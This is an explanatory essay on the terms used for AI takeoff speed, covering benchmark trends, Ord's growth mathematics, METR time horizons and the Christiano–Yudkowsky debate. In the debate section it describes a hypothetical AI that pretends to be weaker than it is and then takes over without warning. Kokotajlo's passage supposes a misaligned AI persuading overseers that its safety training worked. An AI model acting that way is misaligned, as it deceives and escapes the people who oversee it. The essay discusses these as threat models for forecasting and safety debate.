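Fable 5.2's five-month lead is real but not astonishing. Epoch AI also calculates a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score nine times out of ten. For 9 November, that range is about 164.4 to 173.9, which puts Fable 5.2 at the upper edge. The scores can also change. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three fewer than it had by November. Three points equal about two and a half months of progress, or half of Fable 5.2's lead.

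The choice of trend matters far more. Before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, and Fable 5.2 is more than four years ahead of that trend. Measured against the trend in models released since September 2024, it is five months ahead.

The change in 2024 shows both a step and a corner. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 when it came out that September, about 4 points above the older trend line, or eight months of progress at the old rate. This step was noticeable but still within the range of scores that the older trend allowed. The corner had a much larger effect because the slope more than doubled, and the gap between the old forecast and the actual scores has widened ever since. Grace's measure, which is applied to one advance at a time, would include the eight-month step but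 leave out most of the corner's effect.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, is a stronger candidate for "sharp". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits (programs that take advantage of a known software flaw). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

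Part of this jump looked sudden only from outside Anthropic, because the company's staff had already seen an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, was also a very large leap above the earlier trend. Since two companies exceeded that trend within about three months of each other, a corner is at least as good an explanation as a one-off step.

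Commentators also disagreed about which models belonged in the trend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, who tried to place Mythos on the general index. Naam found that it broke the trend of Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all companies, because Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this analysis meant much. If Naam was right, the advance looked sharp only to somebody who followed Anthropic alone.

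"Ahead of trend" is a fairer description of Fable 5.2 than "sharp". Its five-month lead is less than a tenth of the 2007 jump in chess and falls just outside the range expected from Epoch AI's trend. For Mythos Preview's exploit-writing, "a jump" is reasonable if the speaker also gives the seven-month figure, but even the top of the confidence interval is only about a year.

Years alone are an unreliable measure, however, because a year of progress is much larger in a fast-moving field than in a slow one. GPT-4 scored 126 on the index in March 2023, 48 points below Fable 5.2. Suppose the next model alone gained another 48 points. Few people would describe that release as smooth, but by Grace's measure the jump would be only about three and a half years, which is smaller than the chess discontinuity and far below the ten years that AI Impacts treats as rare.

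### Smooth, short and steep

Much of the interest in smoothness comes from its value for safety. In a smooth takeoff, each AI system is only slightly better than its predecessors, including the ones that developers use to monitor it. Barnett thought developers could then deal with many problems as they came up, and that a failure would look more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista, than like sudden world domination. If one system leaps far ahead, developers have to get its values right the first time. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that developers will probably need each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, such as by using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This is a reason to prefer continuous progress even if takeoff is fairly fast.

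But these benefits require time as well as small steps. The reader who listed the causes of smooth and jumpy progress disliked smooth/sharp as a label because a takeoff can be smooth and still be very short. Suppose superintelligence needs a training run of 10³⁴ arithmetic operations, and the first AI useful enough to transform the world needs 3 × 10³³, about a third as many. Both systems may be a long way off, but they would arrive one year apart if the largest training run grows a little more than threefold each year, and about six months apart if it grows tenfold. Developers could build models of every size in between and find no jump, but a government would still have a year or less to respond.

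Arnold had wondered whether "smooth takeoff" and "long timelines" together already captured the time between transformative AI and superintelligence. The example shows that they don't, since its takeoff is smooth, late and short. The reader thought a smooth, short takeoff ending before 2029 was fairly likely, and pointed out that someone who had predicted exactly this in the year 2000 would have been predicting long timelines. (Arnold came away less confident that smoothness was the main thing to name.)

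A smooth curve of test scores doesn't show when AI will become transformative either. Suppose a hospital will let AI read scans unsupervised only once its error rate is below 1 percent. If the rate falls steadily from 5 percent to 4, 3, 2 and 1, nothing changes for years, and then soon afterwards the hospital hands over all the scans. AI's practical impact can therefore take a huge jump even if its scores follow a straight line. The podcaster Rob Wiblin made the same point about the cybersecurity tests in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

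People who look at the same scores also disagree about which thresholds AI has crossed. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman responded to GPT-6 Astra by announcing that AGI was here. Two months later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Neither Brockman's claim nor this result could have been inferred from the index alone.

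"Smooth" also sounds safe. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed a forecast in which AI goes from being able to do a fifth of all jobs to all of them in about three years. He compared such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous in that any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but which you still wouldn't want to ski down. His comparison applies to "gradual" and "continuous" at least as well as to "smooth", since all three words describe small steps without indicating how fast progress is.

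Whether a steep but smooth climb feels sharp may depend on how well people keep up. One commenter on Arnold's post observed that humans can learn from AI systems and use them to understand newer ones. If this works well, human understanding rises along with AI, and whether people are left behind depends on the size of the largest single jump. If it doesn't, the speed of progress will make takeoff look discontinuous, however small the steps are. The commenter expected humans to fall behind.

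Another reader thought all the proposed pairs were too crude, because a choice between two words conveys only one bit of information. Arnold replied that smooth/sharp, like slow/fast, is a scale, so one takeoff can be smoother than another, and that anyone who treats the words as yes-or-no labels will get confused. Arnold thought it would be hard to do better without using actual numbers.

This reply works for models measured against the same trend. Fable 5.2's release was clearly sharper than Fable 5's in both points and months, and nobody needs to decide where "sharp" begins to see that. The reply works less well when the trend has changed. Measured in months of progress at the rate of the time, o1-mini was the sharper advance, with a lead of about eight months to Fable 5.2's five, but Fable 5.2 was sharper in points, with a lead of about 6 to o1-mini's 4.

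## Exponential and explosive

A commenter added "exponential / explosive" to the poll on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. The commenter explained that many possible terms, such as "smooth", might have positive connotations, while "exponential" at least doesn't sound restful.

Unlike "smooth", "exponential" has an exact mathematical meaning, which is that the doubling time stays constant. "Explosive", when contrasted with it, means that the doubling time shrinks. We can therefore compare both terms with the takeoffs people have in mind, and they fit rather badly.

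### The exponent in the growth equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the mathematics of AI that helps to build better AI. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, starts with an equation that economists often use. Let *A* be some measure of AI ability, and let its growth depend on its current level:

d*A*/d*t* = *k*·*A*^*r*

The constant *k* sets the pace. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, a forum post about a similar model, explains that changing the unit of time from years to seconds just divides such a constant by the number of seconds in a year. The exponent *r* sets the shape. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1, so that ability initially grows at a rate of 10 percent a year whatever the exponent:

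| *r* | Shape of growth | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight line | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| ½ | quadratic | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 | exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | 100 |

An exponent *r* between 0 and 1 gives growth faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. If *r* is 1, ability grows exponentially. If *r* is above 1, ability follows a hyperbola and passes every finite level before a particular date, which in the last row is the end of year 10. Ord calls growth singular if it would reach infinity at a finite date.

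Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. A singular equation can still model part of the rise well, just as an exponential models bacteria in a dish well until they run out of food. Growth must have stopped following the equation by the date at which the equation reaches infinity.

Recent models derive *r* from the economics of research. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work, and the models represent this with an exponent λ of at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, which the models represent with a number β above 0. If the number of researchers stays fixed, *r* is 1 − β, so progress is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research, making AI more efficient also enlarges the research workforce, even with a fixed amount of computing power, and *r* becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is then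 singular whenever λ is larger than β. For instance, *r* is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, but 0.8 if λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6.

In these models *A* stands for computational efficiency, not intelligence. Ord therefore thinks "efficiency explosion", or more precisely "labour explosion", would be a better name for what they describe.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with *A*^*r*, all growth that is faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of that equation. Replace *A*^*r* with any function of ability, so that d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). A small gain d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), and adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity:

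*t** = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if *f*(*A*) stays positive as *A* increases and this integral converges, meaning it has a finite value. For *f*(*A*) = *A*², starting from 1, the integral is 1, so ability becomes infinite after one unit of time. For *f*(*A*) = *A*, the running total is the logarithm of *A*, which has no upper limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

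Ord's counterexample is *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*. Growth is super-exponential because *f*(*A*) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of *A*, so ability overtakes every exponential. The running total is the logarithm of a logarithm, which rises extremely slowly but without limit, so ability is finite on every date. Ability grows as a double exponential, *A* = *A*₀^(e^*t*). If it starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

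This kind of growth occurs only within a narrow range, since multiplying *A* by its logarithm raised to any power above 1 makes the growth singular. Ord still thinks *A* log *A* is plausible when the two factors have different causes. For example, if *A* is the number of AI researchers, and spillovers from the others' work raise each one's productivity slightly, in proportion to log *A*, then their total output is proportional to *A* log *A*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had favoured the same formula two decades earlier, for the same reason. Although Kurzweil is closely associated with the "technological singularity", he thought a mathematical singularity unlikely, because it was hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

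Ord also uses "explosive" in his own sense, to describe how much of the growth falls in the final moments before the singularity, so a slower takeoff can be more explosive than a faster one. With *f*(*A*) = *A*(log *A*)², ability grows faster than any hyperbola but less explosively. With *f*(*A*) = e^*A*, it grows more explosively because it lags behind every hyperbola until the last instant, then catches up.

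### The time around the loop

Real feedback loops proceed in steps. An AI system helps to design its successor, but the successor cannot help until the developers have trained it. Ord compares this to a microphone thirty metres from its speaker. The howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone.

Steps of a fixed length rule out singular growth. By any given date, the system has completed a finite number of loops and gained a finite amount from each, so its ability is finite. Suppose each loop takes a year and adds *A*² to ability *A*, which would produce a singularity in continuous time. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, which is roughly double exponential growth.

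Ord calls the length of one trip the generation time. For growth to be singular, the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period. Times of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet this condition because they add up to 1, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly because their sum has no limit. The only other requirement is that the total gain in ability has no upper limit.

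The size of each gain therefore matters much less than one might expect. If the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* years and every trip multiplies ability by 2^*A*, the gains are enormous but there is no singularity. If the *n*th trip instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to ability, there is a singularity.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. He imagined AI doing the research that doubles the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point the speed of computers becomes infinite.

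The doubling time is different from the generation time, which is how long each trip around the loop takes. A loop that quadruples ability in two seconds has the same doubling time as one that doubles it in one second, but only the generation time limits how often improvements can feed back. If each trip takes a year and the gains get larger and larger, the doubling time falls towards zero without a singularity. Such growth would count as explosive in the poll, which uses the doubling time as its test.

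Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around it, take seconds, but Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Automation might shorten all of these times a great deal, but each probably has a minimum.

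If each trip around the loop multiplies ability by a constant factor, and a trip can't take less than some minimum time, takeoff happens in phases. Suppose that human researchers alone double AI ability once a year. As AI takes over their work, the doubling time falls and growth is super-exponential. Once the loop is running as fast as it can, the doubling time stops falling, perhaps at one month. Growth is then exponential again, but ability doubles twelve times as often as it did at the start. Finally, growth levels off as ability approaches a ceiling, either because the algorithms or chips can't get much better or because the AI lacks data on some skills.

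"Exponential" describes two of these phases and "explosive" describes one, so a forecaster who expects the whole sequence has to say which years each word applies to. "Exponential" also covers both the human-speed phase and the machine-speed phase, although society could probably adapt far more easily to the human-speed one. Ord points out that speeding up human progress tenfold would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the dangers people associate with an explosion, without changing the shape of the curve.

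### Christiano's slow takeoff is super-exponential

In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This is one of the main scenarios the poll was meant to rename, and "exponential" is the wrong name for it. An economy growing exponentially at 3 percent a year doubles about every 23 years, so it would never double in four years, let alone one.

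The simplest example of a slow takeoff is a series of doublings that take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. If each further doubling also took half as long as the last, output would become infinite after 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 16 years. Starting from 1, output after *t* years is 16/(16 − *t*), which is the growth equation with *r* = 2 and *k* = 1/16. So this slow takeoff, continued without limit, is explosive by the poll's definition and also singular.

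Christiano's definition doesn't require the halving to continue, and the opening years don't show whether it will. Another economy might have doublings of 8, 4, 2⅔, 2 and so on, where each time is eight years divided by the number of the doubling:

| Doubling | Each takes half as long: length, end date | Eight years divided by the number: length, end date |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 years, year 8 | 8 years, year 8 |
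| 2nd | 4 years, year 12 | 4 years, year 12 |
| 3rd | 2 years, year 14 | 2.7 years, year 14.7 |
| 4th | 1 year, year 15 | 2 years, year 16.7 |
| 5th | 6 months, year 15.5 | 1.6 years, year 18.3 |
| 10th | 6 days, just before year 16 | 10 months, year 23.4 |

For twelve years the two economies double on the same dates. Both pass Christiano's test, and in both the doubling time shrinks towards zero. Output in one becomes infinite in year 16, while output in the other grows as a double exponential and always stays finite. A third economy might follow the path on which each doubling takes half as long as the last until output doubled in a year, and then keep doubling once a year, which makes its growth exponential from year 15 on.

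A "fast" takeoff in Christiano's sense is also super-exponential if growth jumps from 3 percent to 100 percent. The terms "exponential" and "explosive" therefore don't distinguish most slow takeoffs from fast ones. Only an economy that keeps its present growth rate is exponential throughout, and hardly anyone would call that a takeoff.

Yudkowsky's 2008 equation gives an ordinary exponential, although he used it to introduce hard takeoff.

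### Thirty percent a year

In the economics of AI, "explosive" often refers to the speed of growth rather than the shape of its curve. The usual threshold comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for the funder Open Philanthropy. It defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, about ten times the recent rate of 3 percent, output doubles roughly every two years and eight months.

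An economy that grew by 35 percent every year would be explosive by this definition and exponential by the mathematical one. Hanson's monthly doublings would also be both. If growth instead rose from 3 percent to 4 percent over one century and to 5 percent over the next, the doubling time would keep shrinking, so the economy would be explosive by the poll's definition, though economists would not normally call it that.

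Christiano's slow takeoff includes growth both below and above the 30 percent threshold. A four-year doubling needs growth of only about 19 percent a year, while a one-year doubling needs 100 percent. In the economy whose doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, output grows by 25 percent in the twelfth year and 33 percent in the thirteenth, which is the first full year with growth above 30 percent. Under a strict reading of the economists' term, this takeoff is under way for twelve years before it becomes explosive.

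An intelligence explosion doesn't have to bring explosive economic growth with it either. The reader who preferred durations to smooth/sharp in the discussion of Arnold's post considered a world with short timelines and a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself rapidly without more or better chips. If nobody deliberately slowed down, the reader didn't expect world output to grow at even 25 percent a year before AI was very superhuman. (Whether output is the right thing to watch is a question about the next pair of terms.)

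### Linear in Elo, exponential in odds

Ability has no natural unit, so the choice of scale can also determine whether its growth is exponential. Ord gives the example of chess, where a player's Elo rating is a logarithm of an underlying strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. In the usual formula, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1.

Suppose a chess program gains 40 rating points a year. Its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating an opponent who never improves grow exponentially, by about 26 percent a year, which doubles them every three years. The same progress can therefore be correctly described as linear or exponential, depending on the measure.

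Something similar has happened with general AI models. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by a fairly steady number of points each year. Other researchers, measuring the length of tasks that AI can complete, have described progress over the same period as exponential.

Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line and a double exponential into an exponential, so the same takeoff can be "explosive" on one scale and "exponential" on another. Singular growth is singular on both scales, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. Ord can therefore ask whether growth is singular without first choosing between a measure and its logarithm.

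A singularity on one scale can be an ordinary event on another scale that has a maximum. Suppose an AI fails at 10 percent of attempts at some routine task, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. It averages 10 attempts per failure at first, 20 after five years, 100 after nine years and 1,000 after about nine years and eleven months. This number follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 10, when the AI simply stops making mistakes on that task. Ord calls this a "coordinate singularity", a term borrowed from physics, because the infinity comes from the choice of measure.

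### What a time horizon measures

The best-known exponential in AI, the growth of METR's time horizons, has the same weakness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

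METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model works on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. Unlike most paid work, the tasks used to measure the horizon are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and can be scored automatically.

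Ord compares the time horizon to an average time between failures. If it became infinite, the AI could do the benchmark's kinds of task perfectly at any length. The AI might still be uncreative, learn slowly from new examples or be unable to learn on the job. Other systems could also be far better at harder problems of the same kind, or solve them with much less computing power. Ord adds that an infinite horizon wouldn't by itself speed up the feedback loop, because a horizon is a duration, not a speed. A singular curve on METR's chart would therefore be weak evidence of a singular takeoff.

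METR's method does not assume that time horizons grow exponentially. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) sets out the statistical model and notes that an AI model's release date is not used to estimate its horizon. METR plots the horizons against release dates only afterwards, and the points lie near an exponential curve.

### Are the horizons still exponential?

When METR introduced the measure, it found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That comparison predates most of the evidence for faster growth.

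The doubling time has since fallen. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it in August 2025 at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 so far that year. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period and 131 days from 2023 on.

An exponential has only one doubling time, so the two doubling times here mean that growth in time horizons sped up. But the figures fit a single switch to a faster exponential as well as they fit a curve that keeps accelerating. To tell the two apart, METR would need precise time horizons for the newest models, and those are the hardest to measure.

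In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which implies a doubling time of about two months. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no progress to a doubling about every three weeks. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated their human completion times instead of measuring them. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

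*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evaluations, adding some much longer and more open-ended tasks, and reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The term "exponential" may therefore describe progress in coding but not in choosing what to research.

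Errors in the human completion times affect the height of the curve more than its shape. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. Multiplying every horizon by the same number raises or lowers the whole curve without changing how long it takes to double. An error that grew with the length of the task would bend the curve, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one such error, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

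The same distinction helps with a more hostile critique. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares METR-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the chart as a forecast of what AI can do in an office, but growth would still be exponential if the ratio stayed constant. Naam also finds a difference in the shape of the curve, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam discusses the reply that Anthropic may be well ahead.

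There is also evidence from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the result. In the year to October 2026, by an internal version of Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as in the year before, and AI automation was probably the main reason they were still improving at that pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how it reached the second conclusion. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

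A single doubling of the pace of AI progress is compatible with either "exponential" or "explosive". Cotra estimates how much AI would have to help even to keep progress steady at the doubled pace. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters about as much as labour, labour would have to speed up by the square of this figure, or four to nine times. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the necessary speed-up today might be about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

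By this reasoning, AI has to help more and more to keep the rate of progress constant, and progress accelerates only if the help grows even faster. Cotra thinks this might happen. If the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He breaks the loop into stages. More capable models supply much more research labour than he had expected. It is less clear how much extra labour can speed up progress without extra computing power. Limited computing power hasn't prevented the pace from doubling, but it could become a bottleneck later. Some of the recent speed-up may also have come from methods that temporarily made progress easier for any researcher, human or AI.

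The 2026 data support exponential growth in time horizons, with at least one increase in the growth rate. They don't establish that the rate is still increasing, much less that growth is singular.

More data of the same kind may not help much with the last question. Suppose one AI trend doubles every 131 days. Another also takes 131 days to double at first, but each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. After a year, the first has multiplied by about 7 and the second by about 9, a difference no current benchmark can reliably detect. After three years, the first has multiplied by about 330 and the second by more than 100,000, and the second would become infinite seven months later if its doublings continued to shorten. A third trend could match the second for three years and then settle into a steady exponential.

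Ord argues more generally that whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the feedback loop, since a period of weak returns can precede or follow a period of much stronger ones. If monthly growth rates went from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), which is super-exponential but finite on every date, even though the first few months would look like the start of a singularity. Ord therefore considers increasing returns over some range to be evidence for an explosion, but not very strong evidence. He would also look at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall, and suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

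### The pair in loose speech

Most people who say "exponential" use it loosely to mean that progress compounds. This is useful to tell someone who expects next year's change to be about as large as last year's. If ability doubles every year, each year adds as much as all the previous years together. "Explosive" means that the percentage growth rate will also rise, so last year's rate will be too low an estimate of next year's.

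In this loose sense, "exponential" and "explosive" are in the right order. Neither suggests that AI will arrive late or that people will have plenty of time to adjust, which is what the commenter who proposed them wanted. "Explosive" also recalls Good's "intelligence explosion", so a reader who knows one phrase can guess at the other.

Another commenter on Arnold's post described how FOOM could follow a slow takeoff, with progress in "a 'slow' straight line" until it crosses some threshold and "absolutely explodes". The commenter didn't say whether the line was straight on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, but the description is clear without that detail.

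## Economic and atomic

The terms "economic" and "atomic" describe which of two events comes first, not the shape of a curve. In an economic takeoff, AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster before any AI could take over the world. In an atomic takeoff, an AI does something physically drastic before the economy has changed much.

A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposed the terms "economic" and "atomic" to describe one disagreement, between Christiano and Yudkowsky. The commenter's examples of a drastic act included a virus, an attack on rival chips, and the building of a Dyson sphere (a vast array of solar collectors around the sun), none of which requires a nuclear weapon.

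As the commenter understood them, Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect some kind of atomic takeoff eventually, but they differ on whether an economic takeoff will come first. Christiano's answer is "probably yes" and Yudkowsky's is "maybe".

"Economic" and "atomic" describe the order of events and don't suggest a date, so they avoid some of the confusion that "slow" causes. Suppose that in one world output doubles between 2030 and 2034, and an AI disables every rival chip in 2035. In another, output grows by 3 percent a year until an AI does the same thing in 2045. The first takeoff is economic and the second is atomic.

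### The Christiano–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent an evening in 2021 arguing about this order, three years before the commenter named the two sides of it.

Christiano argued that whatever the first world-ending AI does, earlier systems will have been able to do practically the same thing. If an AI can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system from years before could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. He also expected weaker systems to be earning a great deal of money by then. He imagined companies investing trillions of dollars in AI, which would leave little room for one team to leap ahead of the others.

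Yudkowsky replied that better technology often has no effect on the world until it crosses some threshold, such as regulatory approval. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. He added that the company that ends the world might well have the technology for a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car for sale.

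Christiano answered that AI could help build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to allow it, but he thought it unlikely that they all would. Yudkowsky thought governments were quite capable of all making the same mistake, and gave the example that every developed country rejects open borders.

The AI's incentives create another threshold. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to hide 95 percent of what its actions mean has good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one able to hide everything can attack. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ doubles every six months, has reached 200, and thinks it needs 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best plan is to pretend to be weaker than it is for a year. The economy then grows more slowly that year than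 the AI's real ability would allow, and the AI takes over without warning at the end of it.

Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology may not have even 10 percent of the impact. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but don't get a tenth of the way to the moon. Christiano's essay had already answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so a small change could produce a huge gain in that ability. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, he argued, so they should find such gains early and in small steps. Yudkowsky thought this answer replaced the only known example with a guess that AI would go differently.

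The two men then looked for something to bet on. Christiano suggested world output growing by 10 percent in a year "before doom", which he considered very likely. Yudkowsky thought political opposition would make this hard to achieve, and he wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. But he said his view didn't rule it out, because AI might have enough separate uses to produce 10 percent growth before anybody built a more general system. He would concede that such an outcome looked much more like Christiano's forecast than his own.

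Christiano noted a problem with the bet, which was that Yudkowsky couldn't win it until doom. Rapid growth would show that an economic takeoff had come first, but a year without it wouldn't rule that out, because rapid growth could still come the next year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether the order was worth betting on. Yudkowsky said that caring about GDP (gross domestic product, the usual measure of output) felt "pretty alien" to him. He could imagine an early AI doubling world output in four years, for instance by persuading voters on Twitter to open borders and let people build houses. Four years later, somebody would build a stronger AI and everyone would still die. Christiano thought a period of rapid growth would change the world before governments and researchers faced the strongest systems. Yudkowsky doubted that they would use this warning well. He thought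 the response to Covid, when regulators kept working slowly, was a better guide to how people would behave.

### What output can miss

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has made the fullest case against judging takeoff by world output. He argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but the two may depend on different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects them to happen at the same time.

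Cost is one reason they might not. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace ordinary workers, but it could be the power behind a political faction. Another reason is speed. To accelerate the world economy, companies have to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. Politics and war can move faster. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo adds that a misaligned AI might only need to persuade the people in charge that its safety training worked and that its critics are paranoid, in which case it may not need to conquer anything. Many respected people would probably be making the same claims already.

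Kokotajlo also pointed out that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, though growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. If AI resembles a much faster Industrial Revolution, the equivalent of colonial conquest could come before growth speeds up. One reader replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had grown by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

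According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, partly because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could start using them in the months or years before much better versions existed.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* separates two things that both sides had been calling takeoff. Capability takeoff is the rise in what AI systems can do as they approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is the rise in their effect on the world. Measured economically, impact takeoff runs from when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output until AI has raised the growth rate roughly tenfold.

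Capability takeoff can be faster or slower than impact takeoff. If AI improves within a month but regulations and safety concerns keep it out of most workplaces for decades, capability takeoff is fast and impact takeoff is slow. Impact takeoff is faster if people adopt advanced AI more quickly than they adopted earlier systems. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until a misaligned AGI suddenly disempowers humanity. This is an atomic takeoff, though Davidson doesn't use the term.

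Physical bottlenecks can also limit output. In Davidson's growth model, even an infinite supply of AI thinking would only multiply output by about four if machinery and technology stayed the same. Building a house takes materials and equipment, however many AIs help to plan it. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might therefore increase output by much less than a factor of two, although it would be an enormous change in ability.

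Davidson still uses output as one measure of impact, because it correlates with military power and technological progress. But he calls it a lagging indicator, since economic signs may appear only long after AI has become dangerous. He thinks impact takeoff is probably the more important of the two, and also the harder to forecast.

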